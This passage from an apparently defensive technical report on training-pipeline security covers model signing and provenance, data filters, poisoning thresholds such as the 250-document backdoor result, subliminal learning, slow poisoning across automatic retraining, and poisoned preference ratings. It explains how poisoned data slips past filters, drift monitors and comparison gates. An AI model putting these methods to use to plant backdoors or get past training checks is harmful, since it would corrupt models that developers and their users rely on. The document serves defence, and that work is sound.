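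An outsider could settle the question by repeating the compression and comparing the results, as volunteers do with ordinary software. In such tests, more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a version of Linux, came out identical. Liu and Tsai examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of compressed models on Hugging Face and found none that recorded enough to repeat the process reliably. The original weights and any calibration data were available for 148 of them under a generous rule and 111 under a stricter one. Every repository lacked a record of the build environment, such as the compiler and its settings, partly because the file format has no field for these details.

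For four repositories, Liu and Tsai supplied the missing details, a compiler setting and the precise number format of each part of the model, and reproduced seven of eight files exactly on one common type of processor. The eighth came from an older release whose build environment they could not identify. Calibration statistics, which guide the compression, were harder to reproduce. When they recomputed these for one model from the same text, the values differed slightly and changed 141 of the compressed model's 335 blocks of weights. The publisher therefore has to supply the original statistics file and include its digest in a signed record. None of the specifications they examined, including ML-BOM, requires this.

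The result of 0 out of 198 reflects only the settings that publishers record. Guessing the missing settings reproduced at least three of the 198 sampled files exactly, but a gate can't rely on guessing. The result is good evidence that current records contain too little detail to verify a compressed model independently.

### Does a valid signature show that a model is safe?

People often treat a signed model as a safe one. Spelled out, the reasoning would go like this:

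1. The signature is valid, so these are the bytes the signer approved.
2. The signer is the company's training pipeline, so nobody else made or replaced the model.
3. The pipeline ran approved code on approved data.
4. Approved code running on approved data produces a safe model.
5. Therefore, the model is safe.

A valid signature is very strong evidence that the model's files have not changed since they were signed, as long as the manifest covers every file the server will load. It is somewhat weaker evidence that the pipeline made the model, because someone who stole the key or broke into the training workflow could obtain the same signature. The signature alone is no evidence of which code and data produced the model. For that, the gate needs a provenance record from a platform that an attacker could not easily subvert.

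Suppose the support company has all of this, but an outsider gets false tickets into the help desk and the nightly job copies them into the next version of the dataset. Someone approves that version, and the company records its digest. The training service runs reviewed code on the files, produces a model with a backdoor, lists the inputs accurately and signs the result. Every digest matches, the signer is as expected, and the platform meets L3, so a gate that checks only these records allows the model. The records are all correct, but they describe which files went in and which came out, not what the model learned from them.

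The argument therefore fails at its fourth premise, as it does for a base model that was already backdoored when its publisher signed it. Exact reproduction wouldn't help either, because, as Liu and Tsai note, an honest compression of malicious weights reproduces the malicious result perfectly.

A defender of the argument could replace "approved data" with "clean data". The premise becomes much more plausible, but somebody has to show that the data is clean, and a signature can't do that. CoSAI's scheme allows signed claims about a model's properties, such as its benchmark score, so the support company could add a signed report that a backdoor test found nothing. The signature would stop anyone from editing the report, but the report would be only as reliable as the test. CoSAI says that signing does not inherently guarantee performance, fairness or robustness, and that producers must also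 test their models.

### Stopping substitution and recalling models

Signing stops substitution, but only if users check the signature. An intruder can't produce the pipeline's signature for a new file without also compromising the pipeline or its key. The same applies to public hubs and the mirrors that copy them. CoSAI says signing "completely" eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model, which is fair for users who verify the signature against an identity they got from a source other than the distributor.

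A simple signature check does not detect when someone replaces a model with an older version, because the older version has a valid signature too. The gate also has to compare the model's digest with the digest it most recently approved.

Tracing may be the larger benefit in practice. With provenance records, engineers can find the models trained on a poisoned dataset, such as version 41 of the tickets, as well as those built on a bad base model. Without such records, they have to work from memory and file names. Ranjan Pal, Alok Kumar Rai and Bodhibrata Nag describe an example in a 2026 opinion article in Business Today. Researchers had found child abuse images in LAION-5B, a dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. The three write that withdrawing the affected models was recommended, but nobody could automate the withdrawal because no software connected the dataset to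 the models derived from it.

A talk at SciPy (2025) proposed combining signatures, SLSA records and bills of materials so that a company could look up which of its models had used a poisoned dataset. The speakers described this as groundwork for future tools. Such a search can find only what the records contain, and Mukhopadhyay and Nalla found undeclared dependencies in public pipelines, which suggests that many records will have gaps.

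### Does attestation only move trust elsewhere?

Pal, Rai and Nag object that frameworks such as SLSA and in-toto only shift trust from the artifact to whoever attests to it. They note that a backdoored model can have a valid chain of attestations. Their example is a system that reads chest scans in 200 hospitals. An intruder in its CI/CD pipeline could replace the model at every site and still issue valid signatures.

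They are right that trust moves, but it matters where. Without signatures, the support company has to trust the hub, every mirror, and everyone with write access to its storage. With signatures, it has to trust the publisher and its own training service, and it can guard that service much more closely than every copy of every file. A signed claim also identifies its signer, and CoSAI's approach relies on this. A company that catches a signer in a false claim can stop accepting that signer's attestations and recheck the ones it has already accepted.

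Companies can also rely less on trust by asking for attestations from two parties that don't share a system, so that an intruder has to compromise both. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) combines transparency logs with trusted hardware, meaning processors that can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs. This would make it harder for an administrator to forge a record, though users would have to trust the hardware's maker. The prototype covered two case-study pipelines, which shows that the design can work but not how it would hold up against a serious attacker. Liu and Tsai's results suggest that outsiders could often check compression themselves if publishers recorded a few more details, though repeating a whole training run is much harder.

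The objection applies most strongly to a company that buys a signing tool but doesn't change its training platform. An intruder on that platform can get a signature for any model, and the signature may make people less suspicious of the model. For the most critical parts of a system, Pal, Rai and Nag still recommend signed lineage records, hardware-based attestation of the training run, and a CI/CD pipeline whose credentials no single person holds.

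## Checks on data before training

Provenance records identify a dataset but do not show that it is fit for training, so a gate must also check the data before the training job starts. In the computation they need, these checks range from those on where the data came from, which take seconds, to those that require first training a model on the suspect data.

### Approved sources and trust tiers

The simplest rule admits data only from a list of approved sources. Amazon Web Services' guidance *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats* recommends using only trusted sources and recording who changed the training data, what they changed and when. The support company could sort its data into tiers. Replies from its own staff would need only a signature from the export job, customers' messages would also go through content checks, and anything from outside the help desk would stay in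 quarantine until a person approved it. Limiting how much of the training data each tier may supply would also stop the insider who changes only the proportions.

A rule that allows data only from approved sources keeps out a dataset that an engineer found on an unapproved public hub. But it does not stop poisoned data that arrives through an approved source, such as false tickets from customers or edits from a stolen staff account.

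Developers who train large models from scratch can't be so selective. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3, an open training corpus, while Wikipedia supplies 0.067%. A list limited to sites with careful editors would exclude most of the text these developers need.

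### Digests, and web data that changes after listing

If the company records a digest of each ticket snapshot it approves, the training job can reject a copy that an intruder edited later. This check doesn't catch false tickets that were already in the snapshot when the company approved it.

Datasets collected from the web can also be poisoned after they are published. Because of storage costs, privacy and copyright, the maintainers of many large image datasets publish only a list of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images later. Whoever controls an address at that time decides which image the user gets, and anyone can buy a domain once its registration expires. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) calculated that about $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M in 2023, or about 40,000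 of some 400 million. In a simulation, replacing 1,000 images was enough to change how a model classified a chosen picture in 60% of cases. The researchers searched two datasets for signs that anyone had already replaced images this way and found none.

A maintainer can protect the images by publishing a digest of each one, computed when it was first collected, so that the download tool can discard any image that differs. A digest of the list doesn't help, since the list stays the same when an image changes. The maintainers of LAION-5B had published digests of the addresses and captions, which left the images unprotected. After Carlini and colleagues contacted dataset maintainers, six datasets added image digests. As with model signatures, somebody has to check them. Two older datasets of faces already came with digests, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked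 them.

Checking images against exact digests can discard usable data. Carlini and colleagues compared a 2018 download of the Conceptual Captions 3M dataset with a new download in 2023. Of the 3.3 million original images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million of those matched their digests. An exact check would therefore have discarded 62% of the available images, probably almost all of them because a website had resized or re-encoded the picture. A perceptual hash, which tolerates small changes, would keep more images, but attackers can craft pictures that match it. A company that is allowed to keep its own copy of the images should do so, because the copy won't change when websites do and a digest can reveal later tampering, although the original download could already contain poisoned images.

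Wikipedia raises a different timing problem, because developers train on periodic snapshots of it. Volunteers usually revert vandalism quickly, but an edit that is live when the snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimated conservatively that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way if nothing else, such as a limit on rapid editing, had stopped them. Checking a digest would not catch these edits, because they were already in the snapshot when the digest was computed. Holding each snapshot for a day and then applying the moderators' corrections would remove 90% of reverted edits, compared with 50% after five minutes. The support company could similarly wait a week before the nightly job copies closed tickets, so that staff have time to mark the fraudulent ones.

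### Tests of format, distribution and duplicates

A schema test confirms that each record has the expected fields, types and lengths. It catches broken exports and crude tampering, such as a customer's message in the field for staff replies. A distribution test compares a new batch with earlier ones and would detect, for example, a sudden rise in refund requests from their usual 12% of tickets to 30%. AWS treats such shifts as early warnings and also recommends looking for outliers and wrongly labelled samples. Duplicate detection removes exact copies by comparing digests and near-copies by comparing overlapping runs of words. These tests would probably stop someone who floods the help desk with variations on one false ticket.

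Distribution tests miss small attacks. Suppose a dataset has 200,000 tickets and an attacker adds 250 about refunds, each worded differently. The share of refund tickets rises from 12.0% to 12.1%, which is less than its normal weekly variation. But a product launch can shift the whole distribution without any attack, so a failed distribution test is a better reason for quarantine than for a block.

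Developers of large models apply similar filters to raise the quality of web text, and Graf and colleagues measured how much poison gets through them. They replaced comments in stored copies of web pages with attack text and ran the pages through the Dolma 3 process. Of the pages they sampled, 3.4% had comments. Text extraction preserved 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of the pages where a comment survived then passed the filters for format, language and quality. Multiplying these figures gives about a 0.13% chance that a comment planted on a random page reaches the training data.

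The filters removed most of the poison because they discard most web pages, and they treated poison and ordinary text much alike. Only 7.2% of pages with their natural comments passed. Deduplication removed no additional poison.

### Content classifiers

A content classifier examines the text of a document. It may be a simple filter that looks for unusual word frequencies, or a language model used to judge whether each example contains harmful or suspicious material.

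Word filters and judge models both work well against conspicuous attacks. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested them on a standard backdoor dataset whose trigger is an odd made-up word, and each removed every poisoned example. On a less conspicuous dataset, the word filter caught nothing, while a judge that knew the details of the attack caught everything. When the researchers tested their own covertly poisoned data, no filter caught more than 6% of it, even with a full description of the attack.

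The word filter also wrongly flagged 3.6% of a clean dataset, and the judge 7.8%. At the judge's rate, the support company would quarantine 15,600 of its 200,000 tickets, far more than its staff could read. The 6% therefore means little, because a filter that flags poisoned and clean examples at about the same rate isn't detecting the poison.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training, which can also filter out poison. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed poison that consisted of gibberish or repeated instructions. But about two-thirds of planted false claims survived, since a faithful rewriter preserves a text's claims even when they are false.

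### Spectral signatures and activation clustering

As a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Two methods from 2018 use the activations of a late layer to find poisoned training examples. Both were designed for classifiers, which assign each input a label. The support company might use a classifier to sort incoming tickets into "refund", "delivery" and so on.

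*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) starts from the idea that a backdoored classifier gives the same label for different reasons. It labels an ordinary ticket "refund" because of what the customer wrote, and a poisoned one because of the trigger. The method has four steps:

1. Train the classifier on the untrusted data.
2. Collect the last hidden layer's activations for all examples with a given label.
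3. Compress them to fewer dimensions and split them into two groups with a standard clustering algorithm.
4. Check whether the groups look like one population cut in half or two different ones. In the second case, treat the label as poisoned.

Spectral signatures replace the clustering with a score. If rᵢ is the list of activations for example i, and r̄ is the average for its label, the method finds the direction v along which the examples differ most from the average. The score is then

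sᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)²

The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the network. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) reports that this often removed all the corrupted images, and that the retrained network made at most 1% more errors on triggered inputs than a network trained on clean data.

Later tests gave worse results. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that the clustering algorithm always produces two groups, whether or not the data is poisoned. With subtle triggers, the poisoned examples also don't separate from the rest. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), many clean sets of images looked at least as suspicious as sets containing backdoor samples. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tried spectral signatures on sets of 800 images,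 100 of them poisoned, and even specified which class to inspect. The method was set to flag 135 images, and in most sets it found none of the poisoned ones.

Researchers still use the approach where it fits. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), for example, applies it to models of program code. The approach fits language models poorly because free text has no small set of labels by which to group the examples, and because the defender has to train a model before the check can begin. Draganov and colleagues adapted both methods to fine-tuning data by taking the activations from a separate text model, but their attack still worked. The support company could reasonably try these methods on its ticket sorter, but they are mainly of historical interest for the assistant.

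### How many poisoned documents are enough?

Researchers used to express the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs as a share of the training data, often 0.1%. For a large model, that would be an enormous amount of text, so larger training sets seemed to offer some protection. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether they do in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. In the main comparison, they trained each model on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set.

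The backdoor was harmless and was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Success was measured by how much more unpredictable the text became after the trigger, on a scale where an increase of 50 means noticeably degraded text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the increase exceeded 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

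They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where the aim was to make a model comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

The experiments did not show that a backdoor from the original training survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a helpful and safe assistant. They also did not show that 250 documents can teach behaviour more complicated than producing gibberish. In a smaller test, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the output to German.

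Follow-ups in 2026 filled some of these gaps by changing the setting, and their thresholds differ. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, put them through clean post-training and tested whether they would run an attacker's command. When 0.1% of the text was poisoned (about 500,000 documents, judging by their other figures), the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts with one kind of trigger and 10.5% with another. Backdoors can therefore survive clean post-training. But with the weaker kind of trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed, the figure was only 1.4%, based on a single training run.

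*SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share, but no backdoor took hold with fewer than 750, and success became common only from about 1,000. The trigger also matters. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), the backdoor fires only when every phrase in a set is present, and with ten phrases most runs failed to learn this rule accurately from 10,000 examples. The strength of the attack by Draganov and colleagues, however, depended on the share of poisoned data rather than the number of poisoned examples.

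The effect of model size is also unsettled. Hu and colleagues found that attack success rose with model size. Graf and colleagues trained models to prefer one company over another and found that fine-tuning removed more of the effect in larger models. About 40% of the effect remained in their smallest model, and less than 15% remained in a model ten times larger.

The figure of 250 is best read as a result for one simple backdoor with a fixed trigger. There seems to be good evidence that adding clean data is a poor defence against backdoors of this type. A gate that allows poison up to a small, fixed percentage of the data will let through more poisoned examples as the dataset grows.

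### What a 99% filter achieves

Suppose 250 surviving documents are enough, and a filter removes 99% of poisoned documents at random. The attacker must then insert 250 / 0.01 = 25,000 documents. If the same filter wrongly removes 0.1% of a billion clean documents, the developer loses a million. Changing the inputs changes the attacker's task a great deal:

| Documents that must survive | Poison the filter removes | Documents the attacker must insert |
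|---|---|---|
| 250 | 6% | 266 |
| 250 | 99% | 25,000 |
| 250 | 99.9% | 250,000 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 100,000 |

These figures are averages. With 25,000 documents, fewer than 250 survive about half the time, and an attacker who wanted a 98% chance of success would need roughly 28,400.

The filter can also compound the losses that Graf and colleagues measured. At a survival rate of 0.13%, an attacker must post about 190,000 comments on random pages to get 250 into the training data. If the filter then removed 99% of the remaining poison, independently of the earlier steps, the attacker would need about 19 million comments, which starts to look like a serious obstacle.

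Human review of the documents the filter removes is less promising. The filter would flag 24,750 poisoned documents and the million clean ones, so a reviewer would have to read about 41 documents to find each poisoned one. Reviewing a sample is feasible, though, and might be enough to reveal that an attack is under way.

The calculation's most important assumption is that the filter catches poisoned documents at random. In practice, a filter usually catches or misses a whole type of document, because poisoned documents that serve the same purpose tend to share the features the filter looks for. It may remove all 25,000 documents if it recognises the type, but it lets the original 250 through if it doesn't. For example, a filter tested on a hundred known attacks could score a 99% detection rate by catching 99 of them every time and always missing the last. An attacker who used the missed type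 would then need only 250 documents. Attackers can also look for such gaps in advance when a developer's filters are public, as the Dolma 3 filters are.

The share of clean data wrongly removed has the same weakness. Losing a random 0.1% of a billion documents would make no practical difference. But if those million documents all came from a language with two million in the corpus, the model would lose half its text in that language. The support company's filter might mostly remove angry complaints, which are the most important tickets for training its assistant. A gate should therefore report false positives separately for each language, topic and source, and detection rates separately for each type of attack.

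The threshold varies by attack. For the behaviour that Hu and colleagues tested, the attacker needed far more than 250, so the same filter would be a much better defence.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All these filters depend on the poison being visible somewhere in the data. Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found a case where it isn't. *Mechanist* (2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers fine-tune or instruct a "teacher" model to have some trait. The teacher then generates data unrelated to the trait. The researchers discard anything badly formatted or possibly related to the trait, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest.

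For example, the teacher might be told that it is obsessed with cats and then asked to continue sequences of numbers. The student, trained only on those numbers, sometimes names cats as its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also found it in an open Qwen model.

The effect depends on the teacher and the student coming from the same base model. Draganov and colleagues note that it almost disappeared when researchers trained a Qwen model on data from GPT-4o. This suggests that the numbers carry a pattern that affects only a model with nearly the same weights as the teacher.

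Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites a finding that the trait can vanish when the model's standing instructions differ between training and testing. *Beyond Owls* (2026), however, reports that complicated skills can also pass through unrelated data, though imperfectly. In its experiment, a teacher model learned to predict the outputs of a small random network. The teacher's predictions explained 92% of the variation in those outputs, and the student model's explained 38%.

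The experiment already includes a content filter, and the trait still gets through, so a clean result from a filter is no evidence that this kind of influence is absent. The gate has to check provenance instead. If the support company has too few tickets about a new product and asks a language model to invent some, the gate should require the name and digest of the model that wrote them, and treat that model as an input that needs its own approval. If the company has any doubt about that model, a generator from a different model family is safer, though not guaranteed to be safe, because the covert data from Draganov and colleagues influenced models from several families.

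Checks that examine one batch at a time can also miss a backdoor that appears only when batches are combined. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists for other users, the student answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to no other prompts. They suggest that the ordinary lists let the student connect German to the trigger, Michael's name, because without them nothing in the data distinguishes the trigger from the task.

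The same pattern appeared with old-fashioned bird names and with a small image classifier, so it isn't limited to subliminal learning. An engineer could therefore train a trial model on a suspicious batch alone, see nothing wrong and approve the batch, and the backdoor could still appear in the full training run. The trial should use the batch mixed with the company's other data in the planned proportions, and the company should still test the finished model for backdoors.

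## Checks on training runs and automatic retraining

A dataset that has passed every check can still be used in a training job that nobody reviewed. An engineer might start the job with an edited copy of the script or mix in a second dataset. The gate therefore has to allow or block the job before it starts, and it can intervene again while the job runs and after it finishes.

### Before the run: admitting the job

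When the support company's retraining job requests machines from the cluster, the request can list everything the run will use. Under admission control, the cluster compares this list with an approved one before starting the job.

| Item in the request | What the gate compares | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | The commit, which identifies one exact version | An edit that no second developer reviewed |
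| Container image (the packaged software environment) | Digest | An image that somebody rebuilt with an extra program |
| Libraries | A lockfile of exact versions and their hashes | A newer, compromised release of a charting library |
| Base model and adapters | Digests | A different base model under the same name |
| Datasets | Digests | A ticket snapshot that skipped the data checks |
| Configuration | Digest | A larger share for a less reliable source |

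Tan and colleagues list most of these items as claims about a finished artifact. If the gate checks them before the run as well, the company doesn't pay to train a model that the gate would later reject.

The list covers only what the job declares, and Mukhopadhyay and Nalla found that public pipelines often use undeclared files. The platform can prevent much of this by attaching only the listed inputs, fetching them by digest and blocking network access. A script that needs an undeclared file then fails with an error.

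Running every experiment under the gate would be impractical for researchers who try new settings many times a day. They can work freely in an isolated environment if the registry blocks promotion of anything made there. Once they choose a configuration, a colleague reviews it and the platform trains the model again under the gate. The extra run is cheap for a company that fine-tunes a model on its support tickets. A developer whose run takes months can't afford to repeat it, so that run has to be under the gate from the start.

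### During the run: checkpoint tests and halt rules

A long training job usually stops several times and resumes from a saved checkpoint. An intruder who edits the checkpoint before the job resumes can change the model without touching any approved input. The platform can prevent this by computing a digest when it saves a checkpoint and refusing to resume from a file whose digest doesn't match.

The platform can also watch the training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text, the size of the weight updates, and any network activity. These measurements reveal broken data and crude tampering but are unlikely to reveal a careful backdoor. The 250 documents that were enough to plant a backdoor in the experiments by Souly and colleagues were too small a share of the training text to change the average loss noticeably.

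Testing the checkpoints themselves is more informative, provided the tests cover the behaviour in question. Suppose the support assistant starts recommending an outside payment site between two checkpoints. If the platform recorded the order of the training data, engineers can look up the tickets used for training in that interval. Finding those tickets would be much harder if they tested only the final model.

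Halt rules need care because a long run offers many chances for false alarms. With 20 measurements at each of 200 checkpoints and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per measurement, false alarms would halt the job four times on average. It makes sense to halt automatically for events that should never happen, such as a digest mismatch or an unexpected outgoing connection, and to send statistical anomalies to a person. A halted job should keep its last good checkpoint so that a false alarm wastes hours of work rather than the whole run.

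### After the run: who writes the record

From Level 2 upwards, SLSA requires the platform to generate and sign the provenance record. If the job wrote its own, a compromised library that added false tickets during the run could also record that the job used only version 41. The platform doesn't have to rely on the job for this information, because it started the container, attached the datasets and collected the output.

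The platform records which files it attached, but not what the script did with them in memory. A library could generate poisoned examples during the run, and the platform's record would still be accurate. The record's usefulness therefore depends on how well the code and libraries were reviewed earlier.

Test scores need the same separation, since a job that evaluates its own model can report any score. OpenSSF suggests evaluating models for safety-critical uses in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's administrator cannot alter. The hardware then signs a statement that links the model, the test set and the score, and the gate can require a minimum score. The environment also keeps the test set hidden, so nobody can train on it.

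### Repeating a run to check it

The most convincing check would be to retrain the model and compare the weights, but they rarely match. Training uses random numbers to order the data, and fixing the random seed removes only that source of variation. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026), a study of defences for machine learning, lists four others: graphics processors that don't repeat operations exactly, differences in precision between hardware types, small changes in library versions, and undocumented data preparation.

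Computers store numbers with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of additions can affect the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1, but 10¹⁶ + (−10¹⁶ + 1) gives 0. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions can vary between runs. Each training step starts from the weights left by the previous one, so tiny differences can grow.

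Partial re-execution makes the comparison more manageable. The trainer saves checkpoints at regular intervals, along with the state of the training algorithm and the order of the data. A verifier picks some intervals at random, repeats the training on the declared data from the checkpoint at the start of each, and tests whether the result is close enough to the next checkpoint. Because each interval is short, rounding differences have less time to grow.

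Checking a run takes roughly as much computing as the part of it that the verifier repeats, plus storage for the checkpoints. If the verifier repeats 5 of 100 intervals, it has a 5% chance of selecting the one interval that an attacker altered, and a 68% chance of selecting at least one if the attacker altered 20. Even when the verifier selects an altered interval, it detects the change only if the difference in weights exceeds the tolerance for ordinary rounding, and a few poisoned documents may not change the weights that much. The verifier also needs access to the training data, which many companies won't give to an outsider.

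Hardware attestation, which the *Atlas* prototype uses, doesn't require anyone to repeat the computation. Its overhead comes from measuring the inputs and encrypting data as it moves between protected chips, and a large run uses many of them. The support company could reasonably begin with OpenSSF's narrower proposal, since an evaluation is far smaller than a training run.

### Retraining that starts without a person

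In continuous training, new data or measured drift starts a run automatically. The support company might retrain whenever the assistant's drafts need too many corrections, and the new model could be in production by morning. Anyone who can influence the tickets can therefore affect the model without access to any company system.

The assistant's mistakes also become training examples when staff accept its drafts without much thought. OpenSSF warns that when later training data comes from earlier versions of the model, the resulting drift can be hard to correct.

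Drift monitors can help an attacker when they choose the data used for retraining. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026) studies this risk in malware classifiers. A drift detector selects the new files that look least like the training data, analysts label them, and the files join the next training set. In most of the experiments, the detector selected 500 files, which would be about 8% of the 6,212 files in one of the test months. Anyone can upload files to the shared platforms that supply the samples, so an attacker can poison the training set by submitting unusual but harmless files, even if analysts label them correctly. The attacker still has to defeat both the classifier and the detector, and some attacks that fooled the classifier worked poorly against the detector.

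OpenSSF suggests that drift monitors can also point to possible poisoning, but they seem too unreliable for a gate to depend on. *Online AutoML* (2026) tested poisoning of models for networks of connected devices and found no clear overlap between the drift alarms and the samples whose labels the attacker had flipped. A drift alarm is a reason to look at the data before retraining, but the absence of an alarm doesn't mean the data is clean.

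### Slow poisoning and the fixed reference

Before promoting a retrained model, most pipelines compare it with the one in production. Both models answer the same held-out tickets, and the gate allows the new one if its score is no worse and its behaviour hasn't changed too much. The support company might, for example, let the share of tickets for which the assistant recommends a refund change by at most 2 percentage points.

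Suppose fraudsters feed the help desk just enough false tickets to raise that share by 1.5 points a month:

| Retraining | Refunds recommended | Change from the current model | Change from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12.0% | – | – |
| 1 | 13.5% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 2 | 15.0% | 1.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 3 | 16.5% | 1.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 4 | 18.0% | 1.5 points | 6.0 points |
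| 12 | 30.0% | 1.5 points | 18.0 points |

Every model passes the gate, but after a year the assistant recommends refunds two and a half times as often. If the gate allows a change of δ in each round, the total change after k rounds can reach kδ. A stricter monthly limit wouldn't help much, because sampling noise makes small changes hard to detect. If the company measured the share of refund recommendations on a fresh set of 1,000 tickets each month, the difference between two months would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, as large as the monthly shift.

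The remedy is to compare each new model with a fixed older reference as well. With a limit of 5 points from the original, the fourth retraining fails the check. An attacker who knows the limit can stay just below it, but the total change then stays below 5 points however long the attack continues. OpenSSF recommends keeping a signed reference model from the experimentation stage and expects retrained models to behave similarly on the same inputs. The test tickets need the same protection, because if the company draws them from the current help desk, the fraudsters will have written some of them.

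A drawback of a fixed reference is that legitimate changes accumulate too. If the company introduces a more generous refund policy, an unpoisoned model will eventually fail the comparison, and someone will need time to examine how and why the behaviour changed before deciding whether to approve a new reference. If the company instead renews the reference automatically every quarter, it is back to comparing each model with a recent one, only in larger steps. The company also has to keep the old model and its software working. For the support company, a yearly review by someone who knows the refund policy seems worth the effort.

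The numbers in this example are invented, and measurements of slow poisoning over many retraining rounds are hard to find. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, lists "accumulative poisoning" among directions for future work. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) gives mathematical guarantees against attackers who adapt as a model learns, and applies them to a model that scores answers for helpfulness. That model is a simple weighted sum of text features, so the guarantees are far from covering a language model. Comparison with a fixed reference reveals only changes in behaviour that somebody measures, so a backdoor that needs a trigger wouldn't show up in the refund rate.

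### Poisoned preference data

Developers also train language models on preferences, meaning people's judgements of which answers are better. Some come from paid annotators and some from users who click "thumbs up" or "thumbs down". *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a policy report on backdoors and secret loyalties in advanced models, lists poisoning at this later stage among the primary routes of attack, alongside poisoning of the original training data.

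In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what an ordinary user could do to a model with only prompts and votes. They fine-tuned an open model with 7 billion parameters on 2,000 rated answers, 10% of them from the attacker. On multiple-choice questions about invented animals, the model chose the attacker's false statement 51% or 65% of the time, depending on the version of the attack, up from 5%. In open-ended programming tasks, it wrote the attacker's insecure code in 60% of its solutions. Its score on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so a gate that compared only such scores would have approved the model.

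The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share. With 100 of them among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose false financial news 73% of the time, compared with 34% without an attack. But it rarely repeated the false claims in its own words. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, only 16% of open-ended answers contained them. Most of the experiments used a training method that learns from single votes. With direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of answers, the reported rates were 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% in open-ended answers. This looks much weaker than the other results, although Hillel and colleagues call it comparable.

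*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports similar evidence from an experiment that applied DPO to two open models, with 2.8 and 7 billion parameters, after poisoning 10% of the preference pairs. Both models learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned pairs, but this preference only partly carried over to what they wrote for new prompts. This may be because DPO rewards raising one answer's probability relative to another's. If training raises an answer's probability from one in a billion to one in a million, the model prefers it a thousand times more strongly than before but still almost never writes it. Both models also improved on the usual benchmark for this kind of training, so a gate that checked only that score could again miss the poisoning.

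Poisoning a smaller share of the data may be enough for other goals. *SAFER* (2025), which presents a method for inspecting the models that score answers during training, cites earlier work that planted a backdoor through direct preference optimization (DPO) by poisoning 0.5% of the preference data, and other work that manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the labels.

Theory gives a more hopeful view of honest data. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, study an attacker who can only flip existing labels and wants to produce one particular target model. For a simplified form of DPO, they prove that hitting the target exactly requires at least

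‖g‖ / 2β

flips. Here g is the gradient of the honest training loss at the attacker's target, which measures how strongly the honest labels pull the model away from it. β is a setting of the training method, and each flip can cancel at most 2β of that pull. If ‖g‖ is 40 and β is 0.1, the attacker needs at least 200 flips. They also cite an earlier result that an attacker who adds new pairs, and doesn't flip old ones, needs a number proportional to the size of the original dataset.

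This seems to contradict the finding that 10,000 ordinary ratings gave little protection. A likely explanation is that ordinary ratings don't cover the false financial news, so they contribute little to g. Hillel and colleagues suggest something similar when they describe clean feedback as largely unrelated to the poisoned behaviour. If so, the support company gains little from collecting more ratings in general, and should instead have its own staff rate answers on topics a fraudster would care about, such as refunds and payment links.

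The gate can also limit how much each user contributes. With a cap of five ratings per account, an attacker who wants 200 ratings needs 40 accounts, and new accounts are easier to spot than extra votes. The company should store the prompt with every rating, because reviewers need the text to see that a conversation was manipulated.

### Training environments, graders and adapters

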